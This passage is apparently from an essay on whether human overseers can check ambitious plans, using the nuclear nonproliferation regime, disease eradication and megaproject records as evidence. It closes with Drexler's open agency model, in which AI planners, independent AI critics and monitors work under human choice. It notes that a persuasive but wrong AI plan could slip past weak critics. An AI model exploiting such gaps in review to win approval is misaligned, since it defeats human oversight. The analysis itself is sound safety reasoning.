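India exploded a nuclear device in 1974. It had made the plutonium in a reactor supplied by Canada, with American heavy water, after promising to use them peacefully. India insisted that it had kept the promise and called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". This was more plausible then than it sounds now, since the NPT itself has an article on sharing the benefits of peaceful explosions, which engineers hoped to use for digging canals and harbours. India hadn't joined the NPT, so it had broken no treaty. The next year, the main exporters of nuclear technology began meeting in London as what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and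 they agreed on common rules for what they would sell.

Iraq was a worse embarrassment because it had joined the treaty. IAEA inspectors had regularly visited its main nuclear site and reported nothing wrong. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors with much stronger powers discovered that thousands of people had been working on a bomb, some of them at that same site. One of Iraq's methods was electromagnetic separation, which the Americans had used during the war against Japan, then dropped and largely declassified. Officials enforcing export controls had not been looking for it, because nobody expected a country to use such an old method.

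| Failure | How outsiders learned of it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| India's test, 1974 | The explosion | Common export rules among suppliers, published in 1978 |
| Iraq's hidden programme | Iraq's defeat in war, 1991 | Controls on dual-use exports, 1992; wider inspections, 1997 |
| The Khan network | Intelligence work and a seized ship, 2003 | UN resolution requiring all states to outlaw such trade, 2004 |

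The Additional Protocol of 1997 widened inspections. A state that accepts it must declare its uranium mines, centrifuge workshops and nuclear research, and inspectors can visit at a day's notice and wipe surfaces to check for traces of uranium. Roughly 140 states have accepted it, but it is voluntary, so a government hiding nuclear work can decline.

The Khan network exposed a different weakness, because the exporters' rules assumed that advanced technology came from a few industrial countries. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from a Dutch plant in the 1970s and used them for Pakistan's bomb. He later sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea, using workshops as far away as Malaysia. In October 2003 Western governments diverted a ship that was carrying centrifuge parts bound for Libya, and Libya soon gave up its programme.

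The nonproliferation regime was worse than the ozone treaty at finding its own mistakes. Atmospheric scientists reported problems with the ozone treaty at scheduled meetings, while nuclear inspectors learned of these failures from a bomb test, a war and intelligence agencies. The nonproliferation treaty is also nearly impossible to amend, because an amendment needs the consent of all five nuclear-weapon states and every member of the IAEA's board. Governments have never amended it, and have instead made each fix through separate arrangements, often in smaller groups.

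Asking whether the overseers understood "the plan" is therefore a little misleading. The delegates of 1968 could not have described the system that existed 30 years later. They approved a rule and a rough way of checking it. Their successors approved repairs one at a time, usually in response to a specific failure, which made each repair fairly easy to understand but also meant that it came late.

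### Nine nuclear states instead of 25

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he could imagine a president in the 1970s facing a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed countries. There were four at the time. Today there are nine: the five the treaty recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

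Kennedy's numbers are weak evidence of what the treaty achieved, though people often quote them as a measure of it. He was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, so he had good reason to describe an alarming future. Forecasts of this kind also tended to count the countries that would be able to build a bomb, many of which may never have wanted one.

Comparing members with non-members doesn't settle whether the treaty worked either. If 90 out of 100 countries had no interest in a bomb and signed, while the ten that wanted one stayed out, every country with a weapons programme would be a non-member. The treaty would look effective even though it had changed no country's behaviour.

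Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used each state's record of joining other treaties to estimate how willing it was to make such commitments, then compared members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join. The members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The Washington think tank CSIS summarises two reasons they give for this in *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* Governments learn from inspections what others are doing, which makes cheating riskier, and joining the treaty changes politics at home.

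This is the best statistical evidence that the treaty matters, but it corrects only for the kind of willingness that shows up in other treaties. A government might sign many human rights and trade agreements and still want a bomb because of one dangerous neighbour. There are also few cases, since only a couple of dozen countries have ever seriously explored nuclear weapons. Non-members may also feel safer once their neighbours have joined, so they are not a clean comparison group. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that 13 quantitative studies reached varied results, and examines whether statistics can answer the question at all.

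### Other reasons for restraint

Many countries that could have built bombs were American allies. The United States had promised to defend West Germany, Japan and South Korea, with nuclear weapons if necessary, and they risked losing that protection if they built their own bombs.

Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that the threat of American sanctions explains much of the regime's success. Since the late 1970s, US law has required the government to cut off aid to countries that pursue certain nuclear technologies. Sanctions have a poor record once they are in force, but Miller thinks this is because countries that depended on the United States gave up before sanctions were imposed, so the countries that were sanctioned had little to lose.

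Francis Gavin argues in *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015) that the United States has tried since 1945 to keep other countries, including friendly ones, from getting the bomb. In his account, the NPT was one of several tools it used, along with other treaties, alliances, arms sales, sanctions and threats of attack.

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe the regime as collusion between the superpowers, like that of a cartel. Each superpower would suffer if the other's allies got the bomb, so each restrained its own allies on the understanding that the other would do the same. This explains why Washington and Moscow could write a joint draft of the treaty during the Cold War. It also implies that the regime will weaken when the great powers no longer want to enforce it together.

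Most countries may simply not have wanted nuclear weapons. Scott Sagan's *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996) describes three sources of demand: a serious threat from abroad, powerful groups at home who benefit from a bomb programme, and prestige. A country without any of these doesn't need a treaty to restrain it. But Sagan suggests that the NPT itself altered demand by changing what carries prestige, so that Ukraine could gain standing in the 1990s by giving up nuclear weapons, whereas France had gained it in the 1960s by building them.

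The explanations are hard to separate in actual cases. Taiwan joined the treaty, accepted inspections and depended on American protection, but still worked secretly on a bomb. In January 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear official who had been informing the CIA fled to the United States, and Washington made Taiwan shut down the reactor it would have needed for the bomb. The treaty was useful because it gave the Americans a promise to hold Taiwan to, but it is hard to believe the promise would have been enough without the informant and American pressure.

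### A bomb factory the size of a cafeteria

Export controls made sense before the gas centrifuge, when enriching uranium took the resources of a great power. A centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast in a tube, so the heavier uranium-238 drifts toward the wall and the gas near the middle contains slightly more uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas very little, so engineers connect hundreds or thousands in a cascade, with each stage feeding the next.

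Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that this put the bomb within reach of states with quite modest resources. In a passage quoted by Milan (2025) in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, Kemp contrasts early American enrichment, which used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, with the centrifuge plants that were possible by the 1960s. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that made enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, and by 2014 it might cost as little as $20 million. A plant that small is also very hard to detect from outside.

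Kemp examined how twenty countries developed centrifuges. According to MIT News, he found that today's nonproliferation policies would not have stopped past programmes. He concluded that institutions built around controlling technology are no longer adequate, and that governments should pay more attention to why states want the bomb.

Libya is an awkward case for the strongest version of this argument. It had money, designs and crates of centrifuge parts from Khan, yet it never enriched a useful amount of uranium. Even cheap centrifuges need people who can keep thousands of them running together for months. But Kemp's main point doesn't depend on every state being able to build a bomb. If even 30 or 40 states could build one without much foreign help and fewer than ten have one, most of the others are holding back for political reasons.

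This changes what the regime deserves credit for. Supply controls may have delayed weapons programs, particularly before centrifuges spread. Inspections can still matter when the technology is cheap, because a government that expects to be caught may decide not to start a program, provided that being caught has consequences.

### Caught, but not stopped

*What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?*, a paper published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, says that an arms agreement's viability may depend on whether the parties can detect a significant violation in time and on how they respond. In North Korea's case, the response did not match the impressive detection.

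North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. It told them it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, once, in 1990. Plutonium slowly decays into another element, americium, so inspectors can tell from a sample when it was separated. Traces they wiped off the equipment came from several different times, which meant that North Korea had separated plutonium more than once and was hiding some. The IAEA asked to see two waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

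A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production for eight years. The deal collapsed after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium with technology from Khan. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

CSIS points out that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections, and that only North Korea has ever withdrawn. Both are real achievements, but the first makes the treaty look more effective than it was. North Korea built up its nuclear industry as a member, then used the withdrawal clause in the 1968 treaty to leave before testing a weapon.

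Iran hid its enrichment work for nearly two decades until an exiled opposition group revealed a plant at Natanz in 2002. In 2006 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions. Under a deal in 2015, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% uranium-235, to keep no more than 300 kg of it, and to accept monitoring of its whole supply chain. American officials estimated that under these limits Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. Iran kept to the limits until after the United States withdrew from the deal in 2018. By 2021 it was enriching to 60%.

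That is much closer to a bomb than it sounds, because most of the work of enrichment goes into the early stages, when engineers remove vast amounts of uranium-238. By the standard formula, uranium at 4%, ordinary reactor fuel, has already had about three-quarters of the work needed to reach weapons grade at 90%. Uranium at 60% has had about 99%.

### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the United States later joined. The IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors were back at undamaged sites by November. But a second war began on 28 February 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

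In June 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told its board that inspectors had lost continuity of knowledge of 440 kg of Iran's highly enriched uranium (IAEA, 2026). At 60% enrichment, about 42 kg contains one significant quantity, roughly enough for one bomb, so more than ten bombs' worth is unaccounted for. The European Union says that no other non-nuclear-weapon member has produced so much. Inspectors can't complete the accounting formula without a figure for the closing stock, which nobody outside Iran can supply.

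The United States and Iran signed a memorandum that month to end the war, and Grossi said that inspections would go ahead (Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). Inspectors still hadn't reached the bombed sites in November. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the Bushehr power station. The agency doesn't know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

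In September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia and China against. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China can veto any action. The Council did act in 2006. Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict inaction when the great powers stop enforcing the rules together.

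Iran says the attacks have made safe access impossible and that inspections must be part of a wider diplomatic agreement. Some Iranian politicians want to go further. Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026) quotes a senior member of parliament questioning why Iran should stay in the treaty after the attacks.

The bombing wrecked the three enrichment plants known to be running, which inspections could not have done, but it also ended inspectors' count of the enriched uranium the plants had produced. Whether the world is safer depends on where the 440 kg is and whether Iran has kept enough centrifuges to enrich it to weapons grade. Other governments may draw their own lesson from two nuclear-armed states attacking sites that were under inspection.

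### The nuclear powers' side of the bargain

The five nuclear-weapon states promised to negotiate on disarmament, and for a long time the United States and Russia could point to some progress. Their last agreement, New START, limited each to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. It expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries without such a limit for the first time in decades (Lewis and Stein, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026), Russia had offered to keep to the main limits, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China.

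Members of the NPT meet about every five years to review it. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran must never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and complained that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called the outcome "disastrous for this regime".

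That may be too gloomy. The members' obligations don't lapse when a conference fails, and delegates kept saying they supported the treaty. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also broke down over a single regional dispute, and argues that the conferences shouldn't concentrate on such disputes. But they work by consensus, so a quarrel between two governments can stop nearly 190 others from reaching an agreement. By contrast, members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten their controls by a vote.

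In November 2026 the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Their statement set out no steps toward limiting their arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

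## How much can four successes prove?

Each of the four projects achieved much of what its backers wanted, though none did so quite as planned. People can use them to support three different claims:

- Some world-changing results have come from understandable plans.
- A plan strong enough to end the acute risk period need not be too complex for humans to check.
- Understandable plans usually work.

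One good case is enough to prove that understandable plans have sometimes changed the world. Bush's 1942 report is such a case, because a reader without physics could follow it and the bomb worked. One case could also refute Yudkowsky's claim about the acute risk period, that no checkable plan is strong enough, but only if the plan is for a task of the relevant kind. Showing that understandable plans usually work would also require counting the failures, because that claim is about a rate.

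### What hand-picked successes say about the odds

Imagine two worlds in which officials have understood and approved thousands of ambitious plans. In one world 90% of the plans worked, and in the other only 10% did. A historian who goes looking for four famous successes will find them in either world, so finding them gives no hint about which world it is. Four plans drawn at random would be far more informative. The chance that all four worked would be

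0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 in the luckier world

0.1⁴ = 0.0001 in the other

Four successes drawn at random would therefore favour the world with the higher success rate by more than 6,000 to 1. If somebody picked them because they were successes, though, they favour neither world and show only that the success rate isn't zero.

Political scientists made this mistake when they studied five fast-growing economies (Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico), noticed that all five governments tightly controlled workers, and concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with their growth from 1960 to 1982. Repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth among East Asian countries but only 7% across the developing world, where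 the relationship was slightly negative. Slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often as fast-growing ones.

The four projects may have understandable plans in common in the same way that those five countries had weak unions in common. To find out whether the understanding made any difference, someone has to check whether the overseers of failed projects also understood their plans.

### One disease in seven

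Eradication campaigns are useful here because there have been few enough to count. Governments and foundations have made seven major attempts to eradicate a human disease. The campaigns against hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria failed. Those against polio and Guinea worm are still running after about 40 years, and only the smallpox campaign has succeeded. (Vets also eradicated rinderpest, a cattle disease.) The yellow fever campaign had no chance because monkeys carry the virus, a fact researchers discovered only in the 1930s.

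Malaria is the best comparison with smallpox because the World Health Assembly approved both eradication campaigns. It voted for malaria eradication in 1955 by an overwhelming majority. Mosquitoes carry the parasite from person to person, and many of them rest on indoor walls after biting. Under the plan, workers would spray those walls with the insecticide DDT once or twice a year to kill the mosquitoes. After a few years without transmission, the parasite would die out in people and the spraying could stop.

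The malaria plan had a better scientific basis than the smallpox plan, whose 80% target nobody had calculated. The epidemiologist George Macdonald had shown that shortening mosquitoes' lives works much better than reducing their numbers. A parasite has to develop inside a mosquito for, say, ten days before the mosquito can pass it on. If 90% of mosquitoes survive each day, 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, live long enough to do so. If spraying cuts daily survival to 70%, only 0.7¹⁰, or 3%, do. Halving the number of mosquitoes only halves the number that live long enough.

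The malaria eradication campaign failed anyway. *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) reports that the planners assumed they already knew all they needed to and considered further research superfluous. They tried to stop local departures from the central plan, and international money went only to countries that adopted the approved methods. Yet mosquitoes in Greece had already developed resistance to DDT in 1951, which the plan's supporters treated as a reason to hurry. Critics at the 1955 Assembly objected, correctly, that nobody knew how to deal with tropical Africa, and the campaign left out much of sub-Saharan Africa from the start (*The Global Health System*).

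The overseers also had trouble seeing that the plan was failing. An expert committee advised searching harder for cases once their number fell to "manageable proportions". Campaign managers found this too vague and demanded figures, so the committee gave some, such as fewer than 0.5 cases per 1,000 people a year. It insisted that local experience should still guide the decision to stop spraying, but managers soon treated the figures as fixed thresholds. In Sri Lanka, a model country for training malaria specialists, the monitoring system failed to react to four years of worsening results before an epidemic broke out in 1968. The United States, which had supplied more than 85% of the WHO's special malaria fund, had stopped contributing in 1963. In 1969 the Assembly accepted that many countries could only control the disease for the time being.

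The malaria campaign had considerable success in 25 countries, mostly islands and relatively rich countries. But the delegates of 1955 could explain the malaria plan at least as well as those of 1966 could explain the smallpox plan, so their understanding can't explain why the smallpox campaign succeeded and the malaria campaign failed. The difference was partly biological, since smallpox had no insect carrier to develop resistance. It also mattered that the smallpox staff could abandon a method that wasn't working, while the malaria campaign discouraged its field workers from trying anything else.

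Polio is a milder case. The campaign began in 1988 and, according to Geo News' *Ending polio still possible, health officials say, as funding cut by 30%*, missed its first deadline in 2000. Vaccination has since cut cases by more than 99%, but polio often causes no symptoms, so health workers can't trace it as easily as they traced smallpox. The live virus in the oral vaccine can also spread among unvaccinated people and regain the ability to paralyse, so the campaign has to eliminate strains descended from its own vaccine too.

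In 2024 the campaign's managers moved the target for certifying the end of wild polio to the end of 2027, and for the main vaccine-derived strain to the end of 2029 (Global Polio Eradication Initiative, *GPEI Strategy extension*, 2024). Afghanistan had 42 wild cases by late October 2026, twice as many as in all of 2025 (Xinhua, *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases*, 2026). Pakistan confirmed its eleventh case of the year on 1 December (Herriman, *Pakistan reports 11th polio case of 2026*, 2026).

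### A treaty that was easy to read

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is very clear. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The United States had already given up its own in 1969, and Britain, which had none left, proposed the ban. The British draft also banned research on such weapons and provided for on-site inspections. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they settled the final wording.

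Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a little over three months before the signing of the Biological Weapons Convention. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision less precisely, to between 1969 and 1971, and notes that the documents are still secret. The whole programme became illegal when the convention took effect in 1975. It grew to 40 or 50 facilities, some of which could have started producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

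The West got its first inside account of the programme in October 1989, when the director of one of the main laboratories defected to Britain. American and British leaders and officials raised it with Moscow as many as fifteen times in little more than a year, but Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, denied that it existed. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992. Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that three Russian military laboratories remained closed to outsiders.

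Members later tried to add inspections, but in 2001 the United States withdrew its support for the draft, partly because inspections might create a false impression that weapons programmes were detectable. *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat* describes verifying compliance in this field as difficult, "if not impossible", because the same materials serve peaceful biology.

A defender of the argument from history could fairly say that the biological convention's failure doesn't count. The delegates knew what the convention was for, but they couldn't have said what would show that it was failing, so it doesn't meet the definition of an understandable plan. But the same standard weakens the case for counting the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty among the successes, because its signatories didn't know what would warn them of cheating before a nuclear test.

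In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott argues that readable plans can fail because governments simplify the world so that officials can measure and manage it, and the simplification can leave out what made the original work. German foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of spruce, whose timber was easy to count. The first crop grew very well in soil that the old forest had built up, but later crops did much worse, and the damage took about a century to become clear. In the 1970s, Tanzania's government moved at least five million people into planned villages that looked orderly on a map but were often far from the land they knew how to farm.

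Scott thinks the worst disasters happen when a confident government can impose such a scheme on people too weak to resist. His argument implies that a plan may be easy to check because it leaves out the difficult parts. But Scott picked his cases because they had failed, so they are no better than the four successes as a guide to how often readable plans fail.

### How often large projects do what they promise

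Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, has a database of more than 16,000 projects, described in The Economist's *Why do big projects go wrong* (2023). Only 8.5% met their original estimates of both cost and time, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. Just under half met their budgets, according to his co-author Dan Gardner in Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023). The true figures may be worse, because well-run organisations tend to keep better records and are more willing to share them, as *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026) acknowledges about its own data.

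For projects costing a billion dollars or more, Flyvbjerg (2014), in *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why*, estimated that only one in a thousand succeeds on all three measures. He reached this by multiplying. About one in ten meets its budget, one in ten its schedule and one in ten its promised benefits, and

1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,000

This would be right if the three were independent, but they aren't. Flyvbjerg reports that delays raise costs, so a project that finishes on time is more likely to stay within budget. The real rate is therefore probably higher than one in a thousand, though still very low.

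None of these figures measures the chance that an understandable plan will change the world. The atomic bomb and smallpox eradication would both count as failures by Flyvbjerg's standard. The bomb cost four and a half times its 1942 budget and came a few weeks late. Smallpox eradication cost more than its planners had forecast and missed its ten-year target by about ten months.

Flyvbjerg's work matters more for what it implies about checking plans. Overseers who choose between rival plans by comparing forecasts will tend to pick the ones that most exaggerate benefits and understate costs, which he calls the "survival of the unfittest". Reading the plans carefully doesn't help much if their forecasts are wrong in the direction that wins approval.

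Two of the four projects seem to count against stricter checking beforehand, since it might have stopped both the plutonium bomb and smallpox eradication. In 1967 the economist Albert Hirschman argued more generally that people underestimate both the difficulty of big projects and their own ability to overcome it, so their ignorance usefully gets them started. Flyvbjerg replies that Hirschman studied only about 11 projects and told a colleague that he had deliberately emphasised unexpected successes. An earlier study that inspired Hirschman had left out the failures. The plutonium bomb and smallpox eradication have the same weakness as evidence for Hirschman's argument, since we already know that they succeeded.

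### Changes that nobody planned

Many of the largest changes in history had no overseers. Nobody approved the Industrial Revolution, and birth rates have fallen in most of the world, including in countries whose governments did little to lower them. Even malaria has disappeared from some places without a campaign. It died out in the English marshes by the early twentieth century, largely because farmers had drained the land and kept more cattle, which mosquitoes bit instead of people.

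These cases weaken the idea that the world changes only when a human or an AI has a powerful enough plan. They are less reassuring for anyone who needs a particular result by a particular date. Malaria took generations to disappear from England, and no official order could have sped that up.

### Are the four the right kind of case?

The four projects did very different things to the dangers they dealt with.

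| Project | Effect on danger | What it takes to keep the result |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Created a new one | Nothing; the knowledge remains |
| Smallpox eradication | Removed natural smallpox | Guarding the remaining virus |
| Montreal Protocol | Is shrinking the damage to the ozone layer | Controls and monitoring while the layer recovers, and beyond |
| Nonproliferation regime | Contains the spread of nuclear weapons | Inspections, export controls and political pressure, indefinitely |

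A plan to end the acute risk period has to remove a danger. The Manhattan Project did almost the reverse by proving that people could build a weapon capable of destroying cities. It did briefly put one country far ahead of all others, much as Yudkowsky expects AGI to do. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. The United States offered the Baruch Plan instead, which failed, and both countries built enormous arsenals.

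Smallpox eradication and the Montreal Protocol at least reduced a danger. But nobody gained from spreading smallpox during the campaign, and illegal CFC-11 production could continue for years without wrecking the ozone layer. The nonproliferation regime is closest to the worldwide halt that MIRI now wants, because it has to restrain governments that may badly want what it forbids. It has held the number of nuclear states to nine. If, as Yudkowsky believes, a single unsafe AGI is enough to kill everyone, limiting dangerous AI to a similar number of states would not end the acute risk period.

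A defender can accept all this and still reply that the argument is only meant to rebut the claim that no checkable plan could be strong enough, so it holds whether such plans work nine times in ten or one time in seven. Smallpox also weakens one of Yudkowsky's supporting arguments. He asked Ngo why humans hadn't already made the plan if they were able to follow it. By 1958 doctors had been vaccinating against smallpox for more than 160 years, and the English city of Leicester had been tracing and isolating cases since the nineteenth century. People had understood the main parts of the solution for decades, but nobody had organised a worldwide campaign.

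The critic answers that people can check some powerful plans, but that Yudkowsky's claim is about plans that would end the acute risk period. None of the four was such a plan, so none of them can refute his claim. This seems right, but if no past project is similar enough to count against the claim, the failures of malaria eradication and the Biological Weapons Convention can't count in its favour either. The claim then has to rest on the reasoning in "AGI Ruin".

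Even a reliable success rate for understandable plans wouldn't be enough to justify preferring a plan that overseers couldn't check. They would also need to know how often uncheckable plans work, and there is no record of anyone trying to save the world with one.

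## Did the overseers understand the plans, or trust the planners?

In all four projects, the overseers could follow the outline of the plan but relied on experts for most of the science and nearly all of the numbers. Roosevelt could see why a country at war might pay for three ways of making bomb material at once, but he had no way to check how readily a neutron splits uranium. Few of the delegates at Montreal could have worked through the reactions that destroy ozone.

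Delegated understanding means that overseers approve a plan they only partly understand because they have reason to trust experts who understand the rest. Such a plan can still be understandable in the sense used so far, provided the overseers themselves grasp its aim, roughly how it should work and the signs of failure. Whether it is enough for the experts alone to understand the details depends on why the overseers trust them.

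### Believing at second hand

In *Epistemic Dependence*, a much-cited paper in the philosophy of knowledge, Hardwig (1985) argues that it can be rational to believe something without having any evidence for it. Suppose physicists have good evidence that a bomb will work. Roosevelt has none, but he has good reason to think the physicists have investigated properly. On Hardwig's account, Roosevelt is then justified in believing the bomb will work, even if he couldn't repeat the physicists' work, judge its quality or follow their reasoning.

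Roosevelt's reasons are odd because they concern the physicists rather than uranium. His hearing about the bomb did not strengthen the case for it. Hardwig concludes that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence.

Roosevelt relied on Vannevar Bush's advice about the atomic bomb, Bush relied on the National Academy's committee, and the committee relied on neutron measurements that it admitted were poor. The delegates who approved smallpox eradication relied on the WHO's director-general for the 80% target, which nobody had calculated. The first governments to join the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty relied on inspections whose rules a committee had yet to write.

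Overseers could try to avoid relying on trust by learning enough to judge for themselves. Hardwig says a person can do that for a few subjects, but anyone who tried it for everything would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs than someone who deferred to experts. Experts also have to trust one another. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper from the early 1980s with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and perhaps 50 more collecting data, and one group spent another 60 analysing roughly a third of the data, all to find 47 events of the right kind. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. Putting a physicist in the White House would therefore have reduced the need for trust without removing it.

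Willard (1990), in *Authority*, agrees that public decision-makers can't avoid depending on experts, but warns that deference tends to shut down debate. The Manhattan Project fits that warning fairly well. Roosevelt's circle sensibly deferred to the physicists on physics, but barely discussed how the bomb would affect relations between states, a subject on which it had no such experts.

Hardwig allows a layperson to refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying or is covering for colleagues. He says these suspicions matter less among fellow experts because they can test the argument itself. A layperson can also consult other experts, but that still means deferring to experts. If the experts disagree, Hardwig advises suspending belief or admitting that the choice isn't rational. When Bush's engineers couldn't agree on how to make bomb material, he took a third option and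 paid for several methods.

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists evidence laypeople can use to judge experts: the arguments they offer, whether other experts agree, their credentials, their interests, and their track records. Track records are especially helpful because a layperson can sometimes check a forecast without understanding how it was made. For example, anyone can see whether an eclipse happens on the day an astronomer predicted. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since a thousand followers who repeat whatever a guru believes add no support beyond the guru's own word.

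### Who checked what

| Project | What overseers could grasp themselves | What they took on trust | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | What the bomb was for; that paying for several methods would cost more and save time | How much uranium a bomb needed; whether plutonium would explode | British physicists, the Academy's committee and a panel of industrial engineers |
| Smallpox eradication | How the disease spread; that any new case meant the job wasn't finished | The 80% target; reports of how many people had been vaccinated | Little before the votes; later, field surveys, repeat visits to villages and outside commissions |
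| Montreal Protocol | Why fewer CFCs meant more ozone; the schedule of cuts | The forecasts of ozone loss; that substitutes would arrive in time | An international assessment before signing; aircraft measurements and regular expert panels afterwards |
| Nonproliferation regime | The bargain between the two classes of member | That inspections would catch cheating | None on the inspections before the treaty opened for signature; later, mostly intelligence agencies |

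The experts in every row were wrong about something important. The planned plutonium gun could not work, 80% vaccination did not stop smallpox in the most crowded countries, the ozone models missed the Antarctic hole, and inspectors saw nothing wrong in Iraq. It is fairer to judge delegated understanding by whether the overseers had reason to expect that somebody would find the mistakes in time to fix them. If it were reasonable only when the experts were right, it would have been unreasonable all four times.

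The Manhattan Project met that standard best on questions of engineering. The members of the MAUD Committee began as sceptics, and the British and American teams later corrected each other's mistakes. Roosevelt could rely on this process without knowing any physics, as long as he knew that people as able as the planners were looking for errors.

It helps if the people an overseer relies on want different things. A chemical company that made CFCs had a strong motive to look for errors in Molina and Rowland's chemistry, so its eventual acceptance was stronger evidence for a minister than another endorsement from an ozone scientist. In India's smallpox campaign, by contrast, the health workers who hid cases and the supervisors who exaggerated the searches had the same motive for making the figures look good, so the organisers needed separate teams whose own work was not being judged.

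Overseers can also limit how much they stake on trust at any one time. Roosevelt's circle paid for research first and approved the full-scale factories only in December 1942. Earlier that month, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had started the first nuclear reactor, so the plutonium route no longer rested on theory alone. The WHO's members voted on its budget repeatedly, and by 1969 they could see that most of West and Central Africa was free of smallpox. The Montreal Protocol's members promised a small cut, then a review of the science, then a large cut.

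The nonproliferation treaty had the least of this, because members made their whole promise at once and a secret weapons programme produces no visible result until somebody finds it. Unlike most overseers, West Germany and Japan declined to delegate and held back until they had read the inspection rules. But they mainly worried that inspectors would learn too much, so their caution did little to reveal that inspections might not uncover enough.

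Even in the better cases, the safeguards did not cover everything. The only people who checked whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere were colleagues who wanted it built, and no small trial could have given a warning.

### Drexler's division of labour for AI

Drexler's open agency model would organise AI in a similar way. Drexler contrasts it with the usual picture of dangerous AI, in which a single system has its own goals, makes plans that nobody else may be able to read, and carries them out itself. In an open agency, different systems do different jobs:

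1. People set a goal, and several AI systems propose plans for reaching it.
2. Other systems, independent of those, criticise and compare the plans.
3. People choose one.
4. Further systems carry it out in small steps, each with its own budget and deadline.
5. Separate monitors check the results, and people revise the plan.

Most proposals don't get past the second step, and Drexler thinks a badly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. He is thinking of jobs like building a factory or developing a drug, which require many skills over a long time. In a follow-up, *Role Architectures*, he notes that every large human effort has involved people in roles like these. AI would make checking cheaper, since another review takes computing time instead of a salary.

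The systems don't have to be perfectly trustworthy, because Drexler wants little to depend on any single proposal, review or action. People could then use AI that usually does roughly what they want and occasionally makes a serious mistake. The model also partly weakens Soares's point that a real plan branches like a tree, because people can choose again once they see the results.

Drexler's model has a weakness that Flyvbjerg describes in large projects, where the plan with the most exaggerated claims tends to win approval. An AI could write a thousand plans in the time a ministry takes to draft one, so the best-looking one might be very persuasive and still quite wrong. Independent critics are supposed to prevent this, so the model depends on how good those critics are.

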